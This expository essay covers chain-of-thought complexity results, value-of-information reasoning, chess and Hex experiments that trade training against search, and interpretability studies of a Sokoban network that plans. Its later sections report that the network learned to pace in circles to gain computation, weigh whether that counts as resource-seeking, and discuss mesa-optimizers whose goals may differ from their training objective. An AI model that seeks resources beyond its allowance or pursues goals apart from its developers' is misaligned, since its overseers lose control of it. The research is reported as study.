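Suppose a network has to work out the final order of five cups from a list of shuffles. It could apply the shuffles one at a time, which takes as many steps as there are shuffles. Or it could combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,024 shuffles and 20 for about a million. Either way, a network with a fixed number of layers runs out of layers once the list is long enough. Some problems seem even harder to shorten. For example, nobody knows a general way to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed large number, without doing the squarings one at a time.

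A model can get around the limit on layers with a chain of thought, writing down the order of the cups after every shuffle. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) constructed transformers of constant size that solve two basic mathematical tasks by writing out derivations. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves more generally that a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem solvable by a circuit of size T if it has T steps of chain of thought. In the paper's experiments, chain of thought greatly improved accuracy on shuffling and repeated squaring, especially for networks with few layers.

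How much a chain of thought helps also depends on its length. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain that grows with the logarithm of the input length adds little power, while one that grows in proportion to the input length adds more on sequential problems. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is roughly the difference between 10 steps and 1,000. On such problems, test-time compute can produce answers that the network could not give without it.

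Part of this argument rests on conjectures. Researchers have proved that a forward pass stays within TC⁰, but they have not proved that the cup problem lies outside it. This would follow if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. If L is smaller than NL, a logarithmic chain cannot determine whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets. L contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only logarithmically, and NL is the same class for an idealized computer that can guess correctly at each step. The claim about solving systems of linear equations requires L to be smaller than P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe all three conjectures, but nobody has proved any of them.

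One limit is proven and doesn't depend on a conjecture. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* shows that transformers of fixed depth and constant precision can solve only problems in the smaller class AC⁰. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits cannot determine whether strings of arbitrary length contain an odd number of 1s, so these transformers cannot either.

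These theorems all concern inputs that can grow without limit, but every real system has a longest input. For problems of bounded size, training could in principle store all the answers, but the number of answers grows quickly with the length of the input. Five cups can be shuffled in 120 ways, so a table of every sequence of two shuffles has 14,400 entries, and one for three shuffles has 1,728,000. The first table lets a system advance two shuffles per step, which halves the number of steps, and the second cuts it to a third. But a table that gives the result of ten shuffles in one step needs about 6 × 10²⁰ entries, and someone has to compute them or train a network on enough examples to learn them.

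Networks can often do better than a table, because the answers have a pattern. Twenty suitable layers might be enough to combine a million shuffles in pairs, without storing any sequences. But the designer has to choose the depth beforehand. The theorems also don't establish whether training would find suitable weights, even where they exist.

A system can also do its sequential work after training but before its first move. In 2016, Andreas, Stern and Klein, in *Learning to Plan Without a Planner*, trained networks with a thinking phase that ran once per problem, followed by a much smaller computation for each action. In a maze task, a network with eight layers for thinking and four for acting scored 68.2. Networks without a thinking phase scored 59.2 with eight layers and 46.8 with twelve. The experiments were small and preliminary, but they suggest that a network can do most of its run-time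 computation once per problem, before the first move.

### Facts about the present case

The result of a computation follows from what the system already has, so training can sometimes store it, whereas an observation adds new information. The two are still closely related in decision theory. Hay and colleagues trace the value of computation to earlier work on the value of information, and note that in 1968 the statistician I. J. Good proposed using the value of computation to control chess search.

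The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision:

average over possible results e of [expected utility of the best action given e] − [expected utility of the best action without e].

Suppose a delivery van can take a bridge or a detour. The bridge takes 20 minutes if it is open and 80 if it is closed, because the driver has to turn back. It is open on 80% of days. The detour always takes 40 minutes. Without knowing whether the bridge is open, the driver should take it, for an average of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32 minutes. If the driver can find out beforehand, the van takes the bridge when it is open and the detour when it is closed, for an average of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 24 minutes. The information saves 8 minutes on average, so a telephone call to check is worth making only if it takes less than that.

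If the bridge route took only 38 minutes even with the bridge closed, the driver would choose it whatever the news, and the information would be worth nothing. In 1967, Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision, and raises it if there is any chance that the evidence will change which action is best. Whatever the evidence shows, the agent can still take the action it would have taken without it, and sometimes it will find a better one. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey had reached the result in an unpublished note and that Hosiasson anticipated the argument in 1931. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to cases where the agent is unsure what it has observed, as when a driver glimpses a sign in fog.

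The theorem has conditions that real agents do not always meet. Gathering the evidence must not change the facts that matter to the decision. A card player who is caught looking at another player's hand, for example, may do worse for having looked. The agent must also update its beliefs correctly and without using up anything of value. A network with limited capacity might handle a long document badly and make a worse choice than it would have made without the document. The theorem is also only about the expected result, so accurate but unrepresentative evidence can still lead to a worse result in a particular case.

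Training can teach the delivery network that the bridge is open on 80% of days. It can also store the complete plan of taking the bridge if it is open and the detour if it is closed, but not whether the bridge is open today. If nothing in the network's input depends on that fact, any rule for choosing a route will average at least 32 minutes. A larger network or a week of computation would not help. Adding a second weight closed the gap in the toy problem with x², but here only an observation can close the 8-minute gap.

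Training can, however, teach a policy the habit of seeking information before it acts. Suppose developers reward the delivery system for short total times and let it make the 5-minute call. Calling lowers the average to 29 minutes, so reinforcement learning will tend to strengthen the habit. If the call took 10 minutes, the average would be 34 and training would discourage calling. If engineers later repair the bridge and it is then open on 99% of days, knowing its state saves only 0.4 minutes on average. But a policy that no longer learns may keep making the 5-minute call, like the agent that kept collecting keys.

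Settling for a good-enough result sometimes removes the need to gather information. A satisficer that accepts an average of 35 minutes can take the bridge every day without calling. If its standard is an average of 30 minutes, neither route is good enough on its own, and more computation can't change that. It can meet the standard only by making the 5-minute call before choosing a route.

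## Board-game experiments that trade training against search

In chess, both players see the whole board and know the rules, so they have almost nothing to find out before they move and can improve their choice only by computing more. Researchers can therefore use chess and similar games to measure how much training can replace computation at run time.

### Distilling a chess engine

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest test so far of moving planning into training. The researchers collected 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. The chess engine Stockfish 16, which searches through possible continuations, then spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each distinct position. The researchers converted these evaluations into estimated chances of winning, which gave them 15.3 billion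 labelled moves. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the estimates.

The finished program runs the network on every legal move and chooses the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. It never searches through the opponent's replies. It reached a grandmaster-level Elo rating of 2895 against people on Lichess in blitz games, which last only a few minutes. Memorized positions cannot explain this rating, because almost every new game soon reaches a position absent from the training data. The program also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, most of which required several correct moves in a row, although only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data.

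The researchers also ran a tournament between engines. It included AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. Both searched with 400 simulations per move.

| Player | One forward pass | One pass per legal move | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter transformer | – | 2299 | – |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
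| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | – | – | 2711 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | – | – | 2935 |

On the Elo scale, a player rated d points above its opponent should average 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, with a draw worth half a point. The version of Stockfish that labelled the data was rated 412 points above the transformer, which gives it an expected score of about 91%. Search added 566 points to Leela's policy network and 693 to AlphaZero's, so each program should score at least 96% against its own policy network playing without search.

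The transformer's rating of 2895 against people is not comparable with the ratings on this scale. The same network was rated only 2299 on Lichess when it played mostly against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: people resign lost games that a program would play on, the two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable, and programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely.

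They also warn against reading too much into comparisons between engines, because their networks learned from labels while Leela and AlphaZero learned through self-play, and only the other engines receive the full game history. The rows for Leela and AlphaZero avoid most of these problems because each row compares a program with itself.

### The computation that remains

The transformer still searches, but only one move deep. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, and the transformer already evaluates all of them, so more compute could not add moves at that depth.

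Strictly, a policy outputs a move after one forward pass. Ruoss and colleagues tested this with smaller networks of 9 million parameters. With the same number of training examples each, the network that chose a move directly finished about 250 Elo points below those that scored the options. Some of this difference may come from the labels, since a network that learns only the best move gets no information about the others. But Leela also gained 126 points and AlphaZero 215 from evaluating every legal move. Different labels cannot fully explain these gains, because each program learned to choose moves and evaluate positions in a single training process.

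The transformer also relied on Stockfish to finish some games. In an overwhelmingly won position, many moves have a predicted chance of winning close to 100%, so the predictions don't show which moves make progress. The transformer sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any. The researchers added a rule for positions where the five best moves all scored above 99%. The program checks these scores with Stockfish and, if Stockfish's evaluation confirms them, plays whichever of the five moves Stockfish ranks highest.

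Stockfish also did a great deal of searching before training began. Labelling the data took about 8,864 days of engine time, spread across many machines. In the same engine time, Stockfish could have chosen roughly 510 million moves at 1.5 seconds each, enough to play one side of nearly 13 million games of 40 moves. Anyone who needed fewer moves than that could have got stronger play for less engine time by running Stockfish directly, even without counting the computation used to train the network. Later users don't have to repeat this work, because the researchers released the labels and the trained networks.

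The transformer still took about half as long as Leela on each position, even though it did no tree search. On the same type of chip, it averaged 57 milliseconds per position, while Leela averaged 116 milliseconds with a smaller network and 400 simulations. Leela played 559 points better with that extra time. The comparison favors Leela because its developers had designed their network for speed, which was not the aim of Ruoss and colleagues.

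The experiments also bear on Garfinkel's doubt that a network with few layers could plan. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same. The shallowest networks gave erratic results, solving 54.7% of the puzzles with two layers and 40.5% with four. Networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5%, so the benefit of depth levelled off at around 16 layers. Because the deeper networks had to be narrower, the experiment does not show that depth would stop helping if the network could also grow.

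Training a small network on better labels did not raise its puzzle accuracy, which was 84.0% when Stockfish had 50 milliseconds for each label and 83.3% when it had half a second. The network had apparently not yet learned everything it could from the labels made by the quicker search.

### An exchange rate between training and search

Ruoss and colleagues tested a few large networks, not enough to show how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this in Hex, where two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. He chose Hex because changing the size of the board changes the game's difficulty but not its rules.

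Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He varied the number of layers, their width and the length of training, and saved 2,800 versions during training. An existing program plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, so he could measure how far each network was from perfect play. He then let networks trained on the 9×9 board search trees of 1 to 512 positions before each move.

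Each tenfold increase in training compute allowed a program to play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the test-time compute. This held until the search tree shrank to a single position, where the program relies on the network alone.

Jones had expected that improving play would take much less compute at test time than in training, so the nearly equal exchange surprised him. His explanation is that a search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve choices across all the positions that might come up.

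Training does not cover all those positions equally well, and in Connect Four a short search is most effective where the network is weakest. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) studied networks that learned the game by AlphaZero's method. The rarer a position was, the less accurately the networks judged it. But a conventional search program needed exponentially less time to solve the rare positions, because they tended to come late in the game and had fewer continuations.

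More training compute may also go to the wrong positions. In checkers and the African game Oware, Neumann and Gros found that networks beyond a certain size played worse. Many games of both converge on the same few endings, so these appear often in the training data. The larger networks became better at endings and worse at the more important early positions. Ruoss and colleagues largely avoided a related problem in chess by removing duplicate positions. A small network trained this way solved 83.3% of chess puzzles, compared with 49.9% for one that saw positions as often as they occur in real games.

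Harder games also make it more difficult to play perfectly with a single forward pass. In Jones's experiments, the training compute needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. If that rate continued, an 11×11 board would need about 49 times as much as a 9×9 board.

### Dividing a compute budget

Jones's exchange rate can illustrate how a developer might divide compute between training and use. Suppose the developer wants a fixed standard of play and expects the system to make N moves. The total compute is

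C_train + N · C_test,

where C_train is the compute for training and C_test is the compute for each move. Jones's rate implies that

C_test = K · C_train^(−1.18),

where K depends on the standard of play and 1.18 is the base-10 logarithm of 15. The total is lowest when a little more training would cost exactly as much as it saved in use. Setting the derivative to zero gives

C_train = 1.18 · N · C_test.

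Optimal training compute therefore grows as N^0.46, and compute per move shrinks as N^(−0.54). If N rises a hundredfold, training compute rises by a factor of about 8 and compute per move falls by a factor of about 12.

The table starts with a hypothetical system that searches 100 positions for each of its 10,000 moves, with one position as the unit of compute. The calculation assumes that the rate from 9×9 Hex holds throughout.

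| Moves | Best amount of training | Compute per move | Compute for all moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 million | 100 | 1 million |
| 1 million | 9.8 million | 8.3 | 8.3 million |
| 100 million | 59 million | 1 | 100 million |

In the last row, the formula gives a compute per move below 1, but the program must run at least one forward pass. Once a single pass meets the standard, more training cannot reduce the compute per move any further, so the developer should stop training.

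This floor favours the proposed escape because a developer who needs only a fixed standard, and whose system will make enough moves to justify the training, can remove the search altogether. More compute per move would then serve no purpose. Total compute for use still rises in every row because people use the system more often.

Using training to avoid search depends on the required standard of play staying fixed. In Jones's experiments, a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. A developer who wants to beat rivals would therefore have reason to add search again after training has reduced it to the minimum, unless the network already played perfectly. Jones's networks could reach perfect play on a 9×9 Hex board, but search still adds hundreds of Elo points to the best chess networks.

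### Searchless chess since 2024

Newer networks play single-pass chess better and with less computation. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer that treats each square as a token and adjusts its attention to the way pieces move. They trained a 191-million-parameter version on games that Leela had played against itself, searching 600 positions per move. They rated the network against earlier ones, with the 2024 transformer's rating fixed at 2299.

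| Player | Elo rating | Billions of operations per move |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 transformer, one pass per legal move | 2299 | 427 |
| Chessformer, one forward pass | 2374 | 7.6 |
| Chessformer, one pass per legal move | 2466 | 152 |

With one forward pass, Chessformer was at least as strong as the 2024 transformer and used about 56 times less compute. Much of the apparent need for run-time computation was due to a network design that suited chess poorly. But Chessformer still played 92 points better when it used 20 times as much compute to evaluate every legal move.

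If the two tournaments' scales are comparable, the best searchless player is now about 245 points behind the version of Stockfish that labelled the 2024 data, down from 412. It is nearly 400 points behind Leela's older network with 400 simulations, and the strongest engines search far more than that network did. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, but these are on a separate scale and can't be compared directly with the Lichess figure of 2895.

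Leela's developers kept search and put the better network into the full engine, where it added between 105 and 112 Elo points over an older network at three different time limits. When the same two networks played without search, using a single pass per move, the difference was 278 points. Search closed more than half of this gap, but better training still helped at the longest time limit. Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks later beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments.

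Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tried to improve the same network for play without search. The network had learned to imitate the moves chosen by a search, which are not always the best moves for a player that cannot search on its next turn. The researchers had it play against itself using only forward passes, and they reinforced the moves that led to better results. The best version gained 16.6 Elo points, with a margin of error of 8.3. The researchers caution that this was the highest of many results, so luck probably contributed.

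The training mostly corrected near misses. In 71% of the positions that the original network got wrong, it had ranked the right move second. In 390 positions, it had given the right move a probability below 5%, and neither of the two versions that the researchers examined learned to solve any of them. A policy that learns from its own play can reinforce only moves that it tries, while a tree search can return to a move that the network rated poorly and find that it wins. The experiment lasted only 2,000 training steps, so longer training or a different method might achieve more.

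The network's weakness is clearest in positions where one side can force checkmate. Miłosz and colleagues counted a position as solved only if every move the network chose kept the forced mate available.

| Moves to checkmate | Positions solved by the original network |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

Part of the decline occurs because longer solutions give the network more chances to make a mistake, but the network also seems to have more trouble finding the first move when the mate is further away. After a correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four or fewer. If the network solves those remaining positions about as often as other mates in four, it finds the correct first move only about 75% of the time. The same calculation gives 99% for a mate in two.

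A version trained directly on puzzle solutions raised its accuracy on new puzzles from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by 258 points. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the fall to training on positions unlike those the network reaches in its own games. They avoid the term "grandmaster" because nobody has tested such networks at the slower pace of classical tournament chess. Apart from online blitz, the only reported games against a person are five wins over a player rated above 2100, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

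Varying only the search while keeping the network fixed shows most clearly how long search continues to help. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small network of 6.3 million parameters for two and a half days on eight graphics processors. He then rated it against an older version of Stockfish at different search limits.

| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the previous row |
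|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The gains shrink, but the last tenfold increase still yields a score of about 69% against the previous setting, and Braun estimates that the longest search takes less than five seconds. The ratings come from 100 games at each setting and have margins of error of about 50 points, so the exact rate at which the gains shrink is uncertain. A larger network would probably start higher and gain less, but with this one, a player trying to win would benefit from more compute at every level tested.

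Distillation can also teach a network to use more compute when it acts. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a transformer on written-out search trees as well as on move evaluations. The model learned to write out a small search before naming a move, and it played better when allowed a larger one. Ruoss and colleagues' network could not search for longer because it had learned only the results of a search, not the procedure. Schultz and colleagues also taught their model to choose between winning moves, which removed the need for Stockfish in won games.

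Other designs are harder to classify. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a chess policy that looks ahead without a tree search. Researchers have also found signs of look-ahead inside one of Leela's networks, although *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override it. None of these designs has matched engines that search. *CHSM8* (October 2026) describes searchless transformers as still making tactical errors that an engine with search would avoid.

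### What games with known rules leave out

Search may help less outside games. A chess program can calculate exactly what position any sequence of moves will produce, but a system that plans deliveries has to predict traffic, and its errors build up as it looks further ahead. Schultz and colleagues partly tested this by making their model predict legal moves and new positions itself, without a program that encoded the rules. Search still improved its play, but the rules of chess never change and the model was trained on a vast number of examples of them.

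Games also make training unusually easy. A program can play millions of games against itself, each with a definite result, and its later opponents will play by the same rules from the same starting position. Even a modest change to these conditions can make a policy much weaker. In Chess960, the pieces on the back row start in one of 960 arrangements. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the 2024 transformer has a rating of about 2750 in ordinary chess but plays closer to amateur level in Chess960. A policy in a less predictable setting would meet unfamiliar situations more often, so extra computation might help it more than these experiments suggest.

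These games show little about the value of information, with one small exception. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the 2024 transformer receives only the current position, so no amount of training could enable it to tell whether that position has occurred before. Ruoss and colleagues added a check that recognizes when the next move would cause a draw, but the network still could not plan ahead to avoid one.

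## Networks that learned to plan internally

The strongest chess programs use extra time to run a search algorithm that people wrote. Researchers have also trained networks without a built-in search or model of the game, then looked inside them for signs of planning. They have studied one such network, which plays the puzzle game Sokoban, in unusual detail. It performs better with extra computation and learned a way to get some of it on its own.

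### A Sokoban player with no built-in planner

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse and onto marked target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to solve. The levels in these experiments have four boxes, four targets and a playing area of 8 by 8 squares.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on 900,000 such levels by model-free reinforcement learning, which rewards results without giving the system a model of what its actions do. The network is recurrent, so it carries a memory from one step to the next. This memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for every square, and each layer updates a square's numbers using those of neighbouring squares. The main version runs its three layers three times before each move. Each move therefore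 gets nine layers of computation in sequence, but the network can continue on the next move from what it left in memory.

After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels. In the same comparison, a design that simulates future moves with a learned model solved 84%, and one whose layers imitate a planning algorithm solved 56%. When the network was tested on levels with seven boxes instead of the four it had trained on, its success rate fell by only 3.5%.

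A larger version of the network solved 80% of the hardest levels in less than 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a small network took 10 hours but solved 94% of them, so the network did not make search obsolete.

### Extra time before the first move

Guez and colleagues judged whether a network plans by its behaviour, and one of their tests was whether extra time before acting helped it. They made the network wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level. On medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker network had failed to solve in ten attempts, this raised the success rate by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory did not follow the layout of the board, did not improve.

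Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network to find out why waiting helps. The copy has 1.29 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as a small modern language model. The researchers gave it *thinking steps*, in which it receives the same board again and its chosen move has no effect, so each step adds computation but no information. Six thinking steps raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, and the benefit fell slightly beyond sixteen.

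The gain was larger on harder levels with longer solutions. Many of the levels that the network solved only with extra thinking steps have a first push that looks good but blocks the rest of the solution. In these levels, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early unless it had the extra thinking steps.

Extra thinking steps did not always help. In one medium level, the network found a slower solution with six extra steps than with none. The researchers also adapted the network to larger levels made for human players. It solved one of these only after 128 thinking steps. It solved another with up to 16 steps but failed with 32 or more.

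The benefit of added time also changed during training. It appeared within the first 70 million steps. On hard levels it grew until about 200 million steps and then levelled off, while on medium levels it slowly declined. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the network was learning when to think on medium levels. If they are right, it may have gained less from added time there because it was already taking time during play, so the decline does not show that it needed less computation.

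### Walking in circles

The network sometimes walks the player in a loop, returning to where it started without touching a box. This leaves the board unchanged but gives the network more time to compute, because it runs its layers again at every step. Each step subtracts 0.1 points, while placing a box earns 1 point and finishing the level earns 10, so the loop looks wasteful. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these loops on medium levels and investigated whether they were mistakes.

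Most cycles began within the first five steps of a level, before the pushes that are most likely to ruin it. The researchers used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read one kind of information from a network's internal activity, to predict the pushes the network was about to make. On hard levels, the probe's accuracy score was 51 out of 100 at the start of a cycle, compared with 68 at matching moments outside cycles. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 elsewhere. This comparison is weak evidence, because an unfinished plan has more room to improve whether or not the player is walking in a circle.

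Interventions gave stronger evidence that the player circles because the network needs time. If so, supplying that time should make the circling stop. Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles. The researchers also replaced cycles, just as they were about to begin, with an equal number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the player then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps, the median length of a whole solution in the training levels, so the cycle had done little besides give the network time.

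The researchers then retrained the network with an added action for doing nothing. The penalty for moving was still 0.1 points per step, but the penalty for waiting was between 0.05 and 0.1. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more the network replaced circling with waiting. The total number of steps it spent circling or waiting stayed about the same or fell slightly. The retrained networks solved between 60% and 70% of medium levels.

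A smaller penalty for waiting did not produce more waiting, which is a little surprising because an agent that weighed the benefit of computation against the penalty should think longer when the penalty falls. Part of the explanation may be that waiting also delays rewards, which training discounted by 3% for each step. A finishing bonus of 10 points that is 30 steps away is therefore worth about 4.0 points at the start of a level, and a six-step wait cuts that to about 3.3. Halving the penalty would save 0.3 points over six steps but would not reduce this loss.

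The control was a ResNet, a feedforward design without memory that Guez and colleagues had also tested. It computes everything afresh at each step, so when its player returns to a square, the network is in the same situation as before. Probing showed that its plans do not improve from step to step, and Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that it cannot pace as the recurrent network does. Pacing thus depends on a memory in which a plan can develop.

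The scores that Taufeeque and colleagues report can be used to estimate when circling to gain thinking time improves the score. As training progressed, each additional medium level solved was associated with about 19 more points, because solving a level earns the bonus and ends the step penalties. Six thinking steps would therefore add roughly 0.9 points per medium level, against 0.6 points in penalties. But the network trained on ordinary levels and solved 99.3% of them by the end. Even if six thinking steps let it solve all the rest, the average score would rise by less than 0.2 points before penalties. Circling at the start of every ordinary level would therefore lose points, and discounting makes the loss larger. Circling increases the expected reward only where extra computation is likely to change the result.

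This is unusually direct evidence that training pushed the network towards using more compute. The network wasn't rewarded for computing longer, and the step penalty discouraged it. It also had no action for extending its computation, whereas Wang's knapsack agent had one for ending its search. Reinforcement learning still strengthened walking in cycles, which mainly gave the network more time to compute. A smaller, one-layer version does the same, although thinking steps remove a smaller share of its cycles, a little over 60%.

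Not every cycle serves this purpose. About a quarter of the early cycles remained after six thinking steps, and some of those are probably accidents. Once the player has made a level impossible, more computation can't help, and the player tends to walk in circles until time runs out.

*Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for a 2026 conference talk by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, describes the player as pacing until it thinks it can solve the level. That is somewhat more than the 2024 experiments support. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether the player was in a cycle, and it scored 31.0, compared with 12.8 for always answering "yes". They took this to suggest that the network does not represent that it is circling. A failed probe is limited evidence, since the information could be there in a form that a simple classifier misses. But the network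 could behave this way without representing time as something useful. It could have learned not to push while its plan is unsettled, and walking is the only other thing the original version could do.

Whether the circling counts as resource-seeking depends on what the network was given. The network uses extra moves to get more computation for a decision than the nine layers its designers allowed per move. But it stays within the level's limit of 120 steps and takes nothing from anyone else. Like the agents that learned to seize blocks in hide-and-seek, it seems to have learned this behavior because it led to reward.

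### Telling a stored plan from a search

A network may contain a plan without having searched for one. Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions, whereas a search has to evaluate several complete or partial plans and choose among them. A network that had memorized a good route for every level would contain a plan but would not benefit from more time to compute.

Probes can establish that a plan exists. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on a Sokoban network of the same design. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, and another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it. Each probe read only the network's memory for that square. A complex enough probe might work out the solution itself,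 so Bush and colleagues limited theirs to 160 parameters and compared them with probes that read the board directly. The probes that read the memory did far better.

When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes changed as the network computed. In one level, the network began with a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

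A probe can also pick up information that has no effect on behaviour. To rule this out, researchers edit the network's memory so that the probe reads a different plan, and check whether the player follows the new plan. Bush and colleagues steered the player in this way on small levels designed for the purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test on difficult standard levels, using a more precise edit:

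| What the probe predicts | Accuracy score | Edits that changed the action as intended | Same, counting any workable alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of future pushes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player's future steps | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |

The last column counts an edit as successful if it could redirect the box or player in at least one of the three other directions without an obvious trap. Many edits that would have pushed a box somewhere useless failed. Accurate prediction is not enough to show that the network acts on what the probe reads. In the second row, the probe could often predict where the player would walk, but changing what it read rarely changed the player's path.

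The ResNet also represents a plan internally. A probe predicted its future pushes with a score of 84.5, almost as high as for the recurrent network, and was still right about 80% of the time for pushes 50 steps ahead. Probes on separate layers improved over the first few layers, which suggests that the network builds its plan layer by layer within one forward pass. A forward pass can work out a long plan, as Kokotajlo expected in his exchange with Garfinkel, even in a network that gains nothing from more time on a move, as Garfinkel claimed. The ResNet planned less well than the recurrent network, solving 59.4% of medium levels compared with 76.6%, although it has more than twice as many parameters.

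None of this shows that the recurrent network searches, and in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues thought, with low confidence, that it probably did not. They had found plans that the network later abandoned, but no sign that it held two plans at once and compared them. They also looked for a value attached to each plan. A probe that read the whole memory predicted the network's estimate of its final score almost perfectly, but the prediction may have reflected only the number of squares on the player's route. The number of thinking steps each level required was only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve it. This test was inconclusive, because a network that searched with different rules of thumb from A*'s could have produced the same result.

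### How the network builds and drops a plan

The following year, members of the same group traced the connections that produce the plan and found that they could read it without probes (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). The network's memory consists of 96 grids, or channels, each with one number per square. In 59 of them, which the researchers called *path channels*, a high number on a square means that the player will later push a box, or walk, in a particular direction from there.

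To test the labels, researchers repeatedly erased what selected channels had carried over from the previous step. Doing this to all the path channels lowered the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference was not due only to the number of channels.

The plan develops in four stages, which overlap in time.

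1. The network detects the boxes, the targets and the player, and activates the path channels on nearby squares. Paths therefore start at both ends.
2. Learned connections extend each path, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. The connections for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path usually turns only when it cannot continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These stop a path from growing through the obstacle and can travel back along it, erasing the last few moves so that another route can grow.
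4. Where two paths leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains. The network stores pushes for much later in separate channels, so two boxes can cross the same square at different times.

The second and third stages amount to part of a transition model, a representation of what each action does to the world. The network encodes where a push will move a box and which pushes are impossible, although nobody gave it the rules.

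The researchers checked the later stages by interfering with them. In one large level, a path growing back from the target ran into a wall, and the network dropped that branch and found another. When the researchers made the negative numbers at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through it. Similar changes in 512 levels kept the adjoining part of a plan from fading in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9% of cases in the channels for imminent moves, where negative numbers have other uses. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between the competing directions left both routes active.

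On this account, time helps because a layer can pass information only to neighbouring squares, so a path grows by a few squares each time the network runs. If a box and its target are far apart, the two ends of the path may not have met when the player has to move. A thinking step, or a step spent moving in a circle, lets them grow closer.

It also changes the answer to whether the network searches. The network develops competing partial plans, drops those that fail and chooses among the rest, which covers most of the 2024 definition. It is doubtful, though, whether the network evaluates its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the strength of a path to a value, since obstacles lower it and targets raise it, and the slides describe it as "sort of a value function". But the strength does not measure how much reward a path would earn, because the reward penalizes every step. The researchers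 put two unfinished paths to the same target in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer path three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

The network tends to keep the first path that works and suppress the others, so in this respect it is closer to a satisficer than a maximizer. It normally takes short routes because they connect sooner. On a difficult level, more computation still helps until the network finds a path that works.

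The paper goes further and calls the network a mesa-optimizer. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced this term in 2019 for a trained system that itself optimizes for a goal, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. The evidence for an internal planning process is good. Whether that process optimizes for a goal depends on whether path strength counts as a value, and the experiment with the two paths gives some reason to doubt that it does.

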